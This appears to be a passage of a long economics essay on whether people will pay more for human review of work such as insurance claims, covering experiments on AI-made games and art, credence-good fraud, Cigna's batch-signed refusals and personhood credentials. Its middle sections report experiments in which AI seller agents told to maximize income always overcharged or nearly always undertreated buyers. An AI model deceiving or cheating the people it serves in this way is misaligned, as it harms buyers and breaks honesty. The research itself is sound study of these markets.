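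Buyers were willing to pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones. Study 2 included 180 professionals, among them game developers and graphic designers, and in Study 3 a new group of 549 buyers valued games from both earlier studies. Buyers were also willing to pay less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, and they rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI had more ideas. Its one message averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over all three rounds and the amateurs wrote 60.

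The designers hadn't expected this. Amateurs had predicted that their games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals by 17 cents. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

The 10-cent gap in Study 1 mostly reflects a difference in quality. To test for a human premium, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers, but not others, who had designed each game. If buyers value human involvement, the AI's advantage should shrink when they know. With Studies 1 and 3 combined, that advantage was 6.8 cents among buyers who weren't told and 6.0 cents among those who were. The estimated human premium is therefore 0.8 cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

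Blind buyers could not tell the AI's games from the human ones, giving the AI's games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and the human ones 58.2%. Informed buyers had noticed the labels and recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games. In Study 3, knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference among informed buyers.

The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the data are compatible with a premium of up to about 7 cents for human design. That is nearly a fifth of what buyers paid for a human-designed game in Study 1. In that study alone, buyers paid 11.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know the designer and 7.5 cents more when they did. A human premium would cause such a drop, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. Informed buyers still paid more for the AI's games, so any premium was too small to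 close the gap.

### Prints that other people cannot have

The evidence on status reasons starts with a paper that has nothing to do with AI. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people enjoy owning what others want and cannot get. In their model, a buyer i will pay

bᵢ = vᵢ + α × E[max(vⱼ − vᵢ, 0)]

Here vᵢ is what the object is worth to her for its own sake, and vⱼ is what it is worth to the excluded person who wants it most. E stands for her expectation, because she has to guess vⱼ, and α is the strength of the motive. If a print is worth $4 to her, she is sure that an excluded person values it at $7, and α is one half, she will pay $5.50. If nobody excluded wants it more than she does, she pays $4.

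In the first of four experiments, 118 people could buy a custom T-shirt. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die in front of the group to choose a few people who would not be allowed to buy one. The median bid among the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could bid. In the last experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for an art print if all of them could buy one, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, picked by a computer, could. The median rose from $4 to $6. A seller whose costs were at least $2 a print would have earned more from the 60 buyers than from all 100.

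The exclusion was random, so it was not evidence that the print was good. Another experiment, with 446 people, tested whether people bid more because others wanted the print and could not have it. Bids rose with the number of people who might be excluded when the bidder knew that those people wanted the print at least as much as she did, or knew nothing about their wishes. When she knew they wanted it less, exclusion had no significant effect. In the experiment with 100 people, 53% bid more under exclusion and 22% bid less.

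*Art and the Machine* (Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, 2026) extended this line of work to AI. People bid on physical art prints described as made with different degrees of AI involvement. According to Imas, a human-made print was worth 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print was worth only 21% more. He explains that people think anyone could reproduce AI art at any time, however many copies are said to exist.

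These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to the price of each kind of print, not how much more buyers pay for human work. Suppose both kinds sell for $10 when there are many copies. A single human-made print would then sell for $14.40 and a single AI print for $12.10, so a human premium of $2.30 would appear only when the print was unique. In practice, the two kinds may start at different prices. McGurk and Khachaturov, who cite the same experiments, report that even slight AI involvement lowered bids disproportionately, as though it had contaminated the work.

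Status is a poor explanation for why a policyholder would pay more to have a person review the $600 claim, since his review is no more useful to him if his neighbor is refused one. It better explains why customers would pay more for the bank's personal adviser. If they enjoy having what others lack, the bank can profit from keeping advisers scarce even when it could afford to hire more.

### What could reconcile the results

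One difference is the type of good. The games lasted about a minute, and copying one takes nothing from the person playing it. A print can be the only one in existence, and it stays on the wall for years, where its owner can tell visitors who made it.

The players had also tried each game before they named a price, so they could judge for themselves whether it was fun. A policyholder cannot judge a claims review that way. He might pay more for one labeled "human" because the label is his only sign of quality, and the games experiment would not detect that. He would still be paying for quality, not for human involvement itself, so a trustworthy record of the AI's accuracy could change his mind.

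Another difference is that people made the "human" games with an AI, and the label said so. If slight AI involvement removes most of the premium for human work, these games had already lost most of that premium before the bidding. Research on fiction and other creative writing is consistent with this. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated writing lower if they believed that an AI had written it or had helped a human author. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which adds that the penalty could fade or reverse as such writing becomes common. Conlon and Schwardmann could test whether AI involvement reduced the premium by adding games that people had coded by hand.

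The answer matters for human review of insurance claims because adjusters will increasingly work from files that AI has prepared. If policyholders react as art buyers do, a human review will lose much of its added value when the adjuster reads an AI's summary first. If policyholders care only about who makes the decision, the adjuster's use of software won't reduce that value.

What people say they prefer can differ from what they pay for. Sultana and Islam (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, describe a persistent preference for human-made art, even when AI art is of comparable aesthetic quality. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as human-written or AI-written, then measured how much money and work they would offer to read the ending. Readers rated the story lower when the label said AI, but they spent as much time on it and offered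 as much money and work. According to Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, Abel and Johnson concluded that consumers may believe human labor has intrinsic value, but that many seem unwilling to pay for it.

The way researchers ask can enlarge people's stated preference for human-made work. In one exercise from *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), participants valued AI-labeled art 62% less than human-labeled art. But according to Columbia Business School, a human label raised a picture's value only when AI-labeled pictures were next to it. Seeing both labels together reminds people of a distinction they might not otherwise think about.

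Real payments do not explain away the art results, however, because Mandel and Imas also used auctions. The remaining explanations are the type of good and the AI's part in the "human" games, and they could both be right. Sales on an image marketplace suggest that the type of good matters a lot. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied the marketplace after it admitted AI-generated pictures. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported in 2025 that sales rose while human creators were squeezed out. Someone who needs a picture of a lighthouse for a brochure probably doesn't care whether it is unique or who made it.

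### When the decision is about the buyer

Medical advice, therapy and legal help resemble a claims review more than games and prints do, because the customer's own health or money is at stake and he may want to explain himself.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than mental health, physical health and professional ones. People wanted the agent to do more if they trusted it, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling.

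Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while a human keeps some involvement or the final say. The respondents' answers support the first half of this better than the second. When respondents who wanted some AI involvement were asked how the AI should do the task, 66.2% described it as helping or working alongside them, but only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to approve or override it. The human in these answers is also usually the respondent. Someone who wants to approve their own travel booking may not want to pay a stranger to review it, and the survey's only questions about money were about the price of the AI service.

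Wheeler and colleagues review earlier research that gives mixed answers on whether people would still prefer a person if they knew the AI was better. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to rely on it, even when it continues to outperform humans. In other experiments, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them, and they accept it more readily when it assists a doctor. A policyholder may similarly worry that the AI will ignore that he was away when the pipe burst. An AI that asked him about his trip and explained how his absence affected the decision might remove that worry.

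Imas thinks people want human contact in ordinary services for its own sake. His main example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, he points out that customers value dealing with baristas even though baristas aren't artists or performers. He expects people to value dealing with nurses, doctors and teachers in the same way.

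The Starbucks case is suggestive, but the company changed several things at once. Its chief executive credited comfortable seats, ceramic cups and handwritten notes on cups with making customers stay longer. The seats may have mattered as much as the baristas' friendliness, and Starbucks didn't charge separately for either.

An insurer could measure how much more policyholders will pay for a human to review a refused claim. Suppose one refusal in five is wrong. The insurer offers a free AI review that catches 95% of wrongful refusals or a $10 human review that catches 90%, and tells policyholders these figures. If neither review reverses a correct refusal, the AI review of a $600 claim is worth $114 on average and the human review $108. A policyholder who chooses the human review gives up $6 on average and pays $10, so having a person do it is worth at least $16 to him. The insurer could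 also replace the fee with a wait, such as two weeks, to find out how long policyholders will wait for a person.

Policyholders might be paying some of that $16 for accountability. The insurer could test this by promising the same compensation for a mistake whichever reviewer made it. Policyholders who then switched to the AI had wanted someone to answer for the decision, while the rest had some other reason for wanting a person. Neither the delegation survey nor Starbucks's experience provides numbers like these, so the size of the human premium for a claims review is still a guess.

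### Whether a higher price could raise demand

McGurk and Khachaturov make the bolder claim that verified human work will become a Veblen good in some markets. The term comes from Thorstein Veblen, who wrote about conspicuous consumption in 1899. Demand for a Veblen good rises when its price rises, because buyers take the price as a sign of scarcity, status or authenticity.

A Veblen effect, in which demand rises with price, is more than a human premium. Suppose 100 of a bank's customers would pay $50 a month for a human adviser and only 60 would pay that much for an AI adviser of equal quality. At $70, 80 customers would choose the human adviser. The bank's customers value a human more than an AI, but fewer of them buy when the price goes up. With a Veblen effect, more than 100 would buy at $70.

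McGurk and Khachaturov say that nobody has yet systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods in markets full of AI. They present it as a prediction and treat experiments like Mandel and Imas's as evidence for its preconditions. They also cite Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated submissions, as a sign that the market is dividing, though it does not show a lasting difference in price. Their case for verifying human work depends only on buyers paying more for it, so it would still hold if the Veblen prediction turned out to be wrong.

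Imas and Madarász's model implies that when incomes are unequal, a higher price makes a good more attractive to those who can still pay, because it shuts out others who want it. This doesn't depend on onlookers. A fake diamond can look real to everyone else, but its owner knows that nobody longs for a fake. Their experiments, though, excluded people at random rather than by price. A higher price also costs the buyer more money, and the experiments do not show whether the added appeal would outweigh the added cost.

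Buyers might also treat a high price as evidence that a person did the work. Demand could then rise with price as long as buyers had no better evidence. The verification that McGurk and Khachaturov recommend would provide better evidence, which would weaken one of their reasons for expecting a Veblen effect.

The prediction is most plausible for services that rich people can mention to their friends, such as a private tutor or a doctor who answers her own phone. Few people would boast about a review of a refused water-damage claim. If the price of that review rose from $20 to $40, fewer policyholders would buy it, because one who cared only about the money would need the chance of reversal to be better than one in fifteen, rather than one in thirty.

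## Why a buyer cannot tell whether a person looked

A human review is a credence good, so a policyholder willing to pay for one has to trust the seller to carry it out. Economists have studied fraud in these markets since Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and most of what they have learned about mechanics and doctors also applies to claims adjusters.

### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

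Suppose the policyholder takes his refused claim to an independent firm that sells second opinions. (An insurer that reviews its own refusals has another reason to skimp, because a reversal costs it $600.) The firm offers an AI check and a human review. The AI gets easy claims right, but some claims are hard, perhaps because an old stain under the new one misleads the AI and only a person would notice it. The policyholder doesn't know whether his claim is easy or hard.

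Undertreatment means that his claim is hard and the firm only runs the AI. Overtreatment means that the claim is easy and an adjuster spends half an hour on it anyway, because the extra $19.80 of work adds nothing. Overcharging means that the claim is easy and the firm runs the AI but bills him for a human review. If the firm does the same with a hard claim, it has undertreated him and still billed him for a human review.

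All this assumes that the policyholder only wants the right answer. Dulleck and colleagues point out that economists also use "credence good" for things like organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna, whose buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. A policyholder who wants a person to hear him out has the same problem.

An expert's workload affects which kind of fraud is tempting. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Darby and Karni linked spare capacity to doing unnecessary work, and a shortage of capacity to billing for work that nobody did. A review firm with idle adjusters might recommend human reviews for easy claims, while one with a three-week backlog might record reviews that never took place.

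Such frauds are common in older expert markets. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a doctor's relative. This suggests that surgeons are more careful with patients who can judge their advice.

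### What keeps an expert honest

A single safeguard may only change the kind of fraud. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, a customer pays the mechanic only if his car runs afterwards. The mechanic will then do the minor repair the car needs and bill for a major one. If the customer can instead see what work was done, the mechanic can't bill for a repair he skipped, but he may do a major repair the car didn't need.

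Paying only for a working car makes the seller liable for a service that fails to solve the problem. The review firm would be liable in the same way if it had to pay the policyholder $600 whenever it missed a wrongful refusal. An adjuster costs $19.80 more than the AI, so the firm would use her whenever that lowered the chance of such a miss by more than 3.3 percentage points. Hard claims would then reach a person, but the firm would still send easy claims to the AI and could bill them as human reviews.

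Verifiability, the buyer's ability to observe which service he got, prevents that kind of billing. The firm's prices determine whether verifiability also leads to good advice. If the firm charges $15 for an AI check and $25 for a human review, it earns $14.80 on the check and $5 on the review, so it has a reason to tell everyone that the check is enough. If it charged $5.20 for the check, it would earn $5 either way and have no financial reason to mislead buyers. Policyholders who understood this would choose a firm with equal margins, and in theory competition would push every firm to price that way.

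Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market with either liability or verifiability can prevent fraud by itself if it meets two more conditions. One is that the customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis. This is realistic for claims, because an adjuster who has read enough of a file to know it is hard has already done most of the review. If the customer took the file elsewhere, they would pay for the same reading twice. Where a second diagnosis is cheap, customers may waste money going from expert to expert.

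The other condition is that customers are alike. If they differ, experts may treat some of them well and cheat the rest. A review firm could give its full half hour only to policyholders who mention a lawyer.

### How human review disappears

Suppose a human review is worth $40 to the policyholder and an AI check $15, and the firm charges $25 for a human review. An honest firm spends $20 on the adjuster's time and keeps $5. A firm that secretly runs the AI instead spends 20 cents and keeps $24.80. The policyholder gains $15 from the honest firm and loses $10 to the dishonest one, but he can't tell which one he dealt with.

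If the policyholder expects every firm to cheat, he will pay no more than $15 for anything labeled "human review." An honest firm can't cover its $20 cost at that price, so it stops offering human reviews and only AI checks remain. An AI check is worth $15 and costs 20 cents, so it creates $14.80 of value. An honest human review would have created $20, so the market loses $5.20 on every case, even though the policyholder was willing to pay for the better service and honest firms were willing to sell it.

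Human reviews can disappear even if most firms are honest. If a share q of human reviews is genuine, the average one is worth

40q + 15(1 − q) = 15 + 25q

dollars to the policyholder. Suppose competition has pushed the price of openly sold AI checks down to their cost of 20 cents, so that he gains $14.80 from buying one. He will pay $25 for a human review only if 15 + 25q − 25 is at least 14.80, which requires q to be at least 99.2%. One fake in a hundred is enough to put him off. If firms sold human reviews at their cost of $20, he would tolerate more fakes, but he would still switch to the AI once they exceeded about a fifth of the total. An honest firm can't prove itself by charging more, because a dishonest one can copy its price.

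A firm that cheats gains $19.80 whatever price it charges, because that is the difference in cost between the two services. If the adjuster's wage outpaces prices by 2% a year, cost disease raises the gain to about $29.70 in today's money after 20 years. If displaced workers instead pushed the cost of a review down to $6.67, the gain would fall too.

AI also makes it easier for a firm to hide that it skipped a review. Previously, the firm had to send a form letter or pay someone to write a convincing one. Now an AI can write a letter that mentions the stain beside the dishwasher and the plumber's second visit, and sign it with the adjuster's name.

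Losing human review does not always hurt the policyholder. If AI improves until an AI check is worth $25 to him, a human review adds $15 of value but costs $19.80 more, so he is better off without it. The $5.20 loss in the example arises only because the AI is still much worse than the adjuster at doing what he wants.

### Experiments with human buyers and sellers

The example also assumes that sellers cheat whenever it pays and that buyers expect them to. Dulleck and colleagues tested both assumptions in a 2011 experiment where 936 students traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a minor or a major problem with equal probability. The buyer didn't know which, but the seller found out. She had posted prices in advance for two services. The cheap one cost her 2 points to supply and fixed only minor problems, while the expensive one cost her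 6 and fixed both. Solving the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. If he stayed out of the market, he and the seller each received 1.6 points.

The researchers ran 16 versions of this market, with and without liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and the chance to recognize a seller from earlier rounds. Without competition, theory predicts no trade if the market has neither liability nor verifiability, and a perfect outcome if it has either. The table shows the results for markets with neither competition nor recognizable sellers.

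| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment rate | Overcharging rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% | ruled out |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | ruled out | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | ruled out | ruled out |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, while verifiability made almost no difference. In theory, verifiability works because sellers post prices with equal margins, but they did so only about 4% of the time. They most often posted prices of 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because they would split the gains equally if the seller always provided the right service, but she earns 4 points on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one, so she has a reason to undertreat.

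Even without any rule, the market did not collapse, and about 27% of sellers always supplied the right service. Buyers trusted sellers too much, and on average would have earned more by staying out of the market. After a round in which the seller solved their problem, 57% of buyers bought again, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

Competition did not make sellers more honest. In markets with neither liability nor verifiability, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73% and cut the average price they paid from 7.1 to 5.4 points, but the undertreatment rate was 73% and the market still achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Sellers whom buyers could recognize overcharged in 62% of cases instead of 88%, but undertreated just as often.

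These results are probably too optimistic for human review. A buyer in the experiment learned his payoff after every round, so he knew when a seller had left a major problem unsolved. A policyholder who receives a second refusal doesn't know whether it is correct, so he can't learn from it. The experiment's software also enforced liability perfectly by preventing liable sellers from undertreating anyone. A real policyholder would have to prove that the firm had missed something.

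Sellers who were liable for solving the problem still billed for the expensive service in 75% of the cases where the cheap one was enough. A liable review firm could likewise give accurate answers while selling AI checks as human reviews. A policyholder who only wanted his $600 would then have overpaid for the review, but one who wanted a person to look at his kitchen floor would have received nothing he paid for.

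### When the seller is an AI

Erlei ran a one-round version of the same game with people recruited online in the United States. About 300 buyers faced human sellers, and about 200 faced each of three versions of an AI seller. The AI seller was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximize the seller's income. Buyers knew whether their sellers were people or AI.

With neither liability nor verifiability, 66% of buyers approached a human seller, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI. Buyers had good reason to hesitate over the AI, because it always supplied the cheap service at the expensive price. Between 15% and 20% of human sellers overcharged, although almost all of them could have profited from it. Liability closed the gap in trust, with 77% or 78% of buyers entering the market whether the seller was a human or an AI.

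Sellers still had a reason to use the AI. Without either rule, four human sellers earned a total of 3.2 points, while four AI sellers earned 5.2 to 10. This gain came from the buyers, who as a group earned 7.4 points from human sellers but at most 3.6 from the AI, and lost money with two of its three versions.

Buyers knew which sellers were AI, so the experiment did not test what happens when a seller hides that it is AI. A firm that passed its AI off as a person would presumably attract the 66% who trusted people and then give them the AI's service. Each buyer who discovers the deception has less reason to trust the next honest firm.

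In a further experiment with 610 buyers, human sellers could delegate their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When neither liability nor verifiability applied, letting buyers see the goal raised the share of sellers who picked an AI that maximized both sides' total payoff from 20% to 58%, and lowered the share who picked a self-interested AI from 53% to 11%. The market produced 74% of the possible income when the goals were visible, compared with 52% when they were secret. An AI seller can offer evidence of its intentions that a human seller cannot, provided that buyers can believe it. Buyers in the experiment could believe it because the researcher displayed the actual instructions, but a review firm could publish one set of instructions and run another.

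The buyer may be an AI too, for instance if the policyholder tells his agent to find a good human review for under $30. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 act as both buyers and sellers. In one-round markets without liability or verifiability, the buying agents stayed out unless the sellers had instructions to maximize the total payoff. When there was liability, all the buying agents bought.

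When the same agents met for 16 rounds, trade recovered as sellers cut their prices and most buying agents entered once prices were low enough. But sellers remained dishonest. Those with no particular instructions undertreated in 99.8% of cases, compared with 73% for the students in the equivalent market of 2011. Verifiability did not help, because the buying agents looked at how low the prices were and ignored the incentives that the margins gave sellers. Letting buying agents recognize individual sellers had mixed effects.

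The selling agents' instructions mattered far more than these rules. When Erlei and Meub told the agents to consider only fairness between buyer and seller, the undertreatment rate fell to about 2%. Agents that aimed for the highest total payoff were almost as honest, but they set their prices so low that they lost money, which no real firm could keep doing.

Both studies used models that are no longer the best available, and newer ones may negotiate more shrewdly. Still, the 16-round markets suggest that the market in the worked example might not collapse. Agents might instead keep paying $3 each for "human reviews" from sellers who never involve a human, because a bad service seems acceptable at a low price. Sellers would still use the label, but buyers could no longer treat it as evidence that a person had read the file.

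### When buyers can check the expert's advice

The policyholder's own AI agent can also read the policy and tell him whether the refusal looks wrong. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) analyzes what happens as such checking gets cheaper. In the model, a single expert posts a price for each treatment, examines the problem and recommends a treatment. The buyer can then pay for information before she accepts or walks away. If she accepts, the expert must solve the problem, but she can't see which treatment he used.

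In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of problems are major. Fixing a major problem is worth 5 to the buyer and costs the expert 4, while fixing a minor one is worth 3 and costs 1. If checking is too expensive to do, the expert charges 5 and 3, the most that each repair is worth. Buyers turn down half of all expensive recommendations, which keeps him honest. If he calls a minor problem major, he earns 4 half the time, for an average of 2, and he earns the same 2 for certain by telling the truth. But the refusals leave half of the major problems unrepaired, and buyers gain nothing from the repairs they accept, because they pay exactly what each one is worth.

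If checking is free, the expert has no reason to lie. He tells the truth and buyers accept every recommendation, but he still charges 5 and 3, so he keeps the entire gain.

Buyers come out ahead only when the cost of checking a recommendation is intermediate. If a repair is priced at its full value to the buyer, she would rather walk away than pay to check, so the expert has to lower his price until checking is worthwhile. At one intermediate cost of checking, his best price for the expensive treatment is about 4.8 instead of 5. He also has to lie occasionally, because nobody would pay to check an expert who never lied.

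Kim concludes that AI tools help buyers by making checks affordable, but that making checks free would be a mistake. The second conclusion assumes there is only one expert. If several experts competed, they might have to share the gains with buyers even when checking cost nothing. The benefit to buyers is small in his example, at most about 0.05 per case, while the expert earns more than 1.6.

Kim's buyer investigates whether she has a major problem. Similarly, the policyholder could investigate whether his claim is hard enough to need a person, and an AI agent may soon do this well for 20 cents. But if he then buys a human review, the same agent cannot tell whether the adjuster opened the file. It can judge the letter she signed, but a good AI could have written that letter.

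### Refusals signed in 1.2 seconds

The best-documented case of missing attention comes from American health insurance. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

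The system, called PXDX, was more than a decade old and did not need modern AI. It compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and turned down payment if the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Another doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in two months, according to a company scorecard.

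Cigna said it was "incorrect" that the system let its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, defended it by saying that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would make medicine more expensive.

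Former executives said that a refusal with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 a claim. Proper reviews at $200 each would have cost more than the refusals saved. Nominal review therefore made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna had previously paid, as well as making existing refusals cheaper.

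Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of Dopke's refusals for a $350 blood test. The letter's vague wording made him suspect that she had not taken much care. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no documented vitamin D deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal.

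In credence-good theory, van Terheyden's case was undertreatment, because a doctor who had read his file might well have approved the test. Other refusals were probably correct, but those patients were closer to being overcharged, because their insurance was supposed to include a doctor's judgment and they got a computer match with a doctor's signature. According to former employees, the doctors saw no patient records at all, which is different from reading a file and trusting the machine too much. Future patients may also lack the clue van Terheyden had, since an AI could write a letter full of details from the patient's own file.

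Whether Cigna broke the law is still in dispute. Patients sued in July 2023, and they allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review." Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed at the end of March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes a ruling that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That left two named plaintiffs, who still hope to represent a larger class of patients.

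Standing is hard to establish because a patient suing over a review that never happened first has to show that his claim went through the system that skipped it. Only the insurer's records can show this, and the letters leave it out. The public learned about the 1.2 seconds because reporters obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees.

### When the worker substitutes the AI

At Cigna the company designed the shortcut, but an individual worker could also take one without telling her employer. An honest review firm might pay a freelance adjuster $20 for each file she reviews at home. She could give the file to a chatbot, spend two minutes editing its answer and collect the $20. The firm would then sell her work in good faith as half an hour of human attention. It could not tell whether she had read the file, just as the policyholder cannot tell whether anyone at the firm did.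 Liability would help only if the chatbot made mistakes that somebody noticed.

People paid to answer surveys or label data can also let a chatbot do the work, and there may be no mistake to notice. If a polling company asks 1,000 people about a new tax and 300 of them let a chatbot answer, every reply may be sensible and well written, but the poll no longer measures the opinions of 1,000 people. The company can't hold anyone liable for a wrong answer, because an opinion has no right answer to compare it with.

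If a coaching service secretly replaced its human coaches with a chatbot, its customers would have the same problem. They paid to talk to a person, but they might feel better after every conversation and have no failure to complain about. To be protected, they would need evidence that a particular person had read their messages and replied, not just a guarantee of good results.

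## Ways of proving that a person attended, and what they cost

Evidence that a person read a file has to be cheap. A review firm that charges $25 and pays its adjuster $20 has at most $5 to spend on proving that she did the work. The evidence also has to be hard to fake, because a firm that fakes it saves $19.80 a review. Several cheap methods can prove that a real person is behind an account, but it is much harder to prove what she did with the file.

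### Proving that somebody is a person

A personhood credential digitally proves that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, without revealing who that person is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues introduced the term in *Personhood credentials* (2024), building on research into anonymous credentials that goes back to the 1980s.

An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that an applicant is a person and gives her one credential, which she keeps on her phone. When she opens an account with a review firm, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The firm always sees her under the same pseudonym, and other services see different ones. Adler and colleagues require that the issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link a person's pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the firms pool their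 data. A firm that catches her faking reviews can therefore ban her permanently without learning her name.

Anonymity suits an online forum better than a claims review. The policyholder may want to know who is responsible for the decision, and he can't report a reviewer to a licensing board if he knows only a pseudonym.

The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, two limits that Adler and colleagues saw in the AI of 2024. That cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve efficiently. If an AI found an efficient way to solve one of them, issuers would have to rebuild the credentials that depend on it, but the idea behind the credentials would still work.

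The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Applicants visit an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises to confirm that each person is unique. Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, reports that by July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined and Orbs had verified over 18 million of them. World also offers weaker proofs. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists a selfie as the lowest level of assurance, an official ID as medium and the Orb as high.

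*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a version for Zoom calls that went on general sale to companies in October 2026. Software compares the Orb's picture with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. The badge stays active for 24 hours, and employers can extend that to 30 days. An insurer that chose the 30-day setting would cover more than 300 of an adjuster's half-hour reviews with a single check.

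World also says it can confirm that the same verified person is present throughout an interaction, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. That would be better proof of presence, but not of attention, since the adjuster could spend the half hour reading her messages. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to verify that a real person approved an AI system's action. But a person can approve something with little attention, as Cigna's doctors did when they approved refusals at 1.2 seconds each.

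### What real and fake checks cost

Checking a real identity costs little. The payments company Stripe charges $1.50 to match an identity document with a selfie and 50 cents to look up a US Social Security number, according to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*. Didit charges 33 cents for a full check: 15 cents for the document, 10 cents to confirm that the face is live, 5 cents to match the face and 3 cents to check the device and its IP address. World ID is free for users. Apps will pay for it, probably based on how many people use it each month, according to Catenaa's *World ID expands with Tinder Zoom features*. At Stripe's price of $1.50, one check every morning would add about 9 cents to each of an adjuster's sixteen reviews.

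Many websites accept a weaker proof, a code sent to a phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of their prices. Over the year to July 2025, they charged an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

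They also tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts. This worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another, largely because platforms block virtual phone numbers but struggle to tell a seller's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If both sellers charged 26 cents per attempt, a verified account would cost $1.24 from the first and less than 30 cents from the second.

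These prices limit what a text-message check can protect. Somebody who wants 10,000 fake British accounts to promote a song has to pay about $1,000, or 10 cents each, which may deter him. The same 10 cents will hardly deter somebody who expects to save $19.80 on every fake review.

### Rented accounts and pasted answers

An Orb or a passport check is harder to fake than a phone number, but a cheat can use a real person's account instead. Suppose a freelance adjuster passes every check and then rents out her account for $100 a day. In one day, the renter has an AI do sixteen reviews that pay $20 each. He collects $320, pays her $100, spends $3.20 on the AI and keeps $216.80.

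Allowing only one credential per person helps limit the renting of credentials. If the firm allows sixteen reviews a day per credential, the renter needs another willing person for every sixteen daily reviews. Frequent face checks would also make renting a nuisance, since the owner would have to keep appearing on camera, though she might just charge more.

She can also cheat without a renter by passing the face check and then pasting in a chatbot's answers. At two minutes a file, sixteen files take her 32 minutes, and she still earns $320. She correctly passes every identity check, because she is who she claims to be.

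Presence is much easier to prove than attention. A camera can match a face, and a database can match a passport number. Attention leaves indirect traces, such as a well-argued letter, and an AI can now produce most of those.

### Certificates for human-made work

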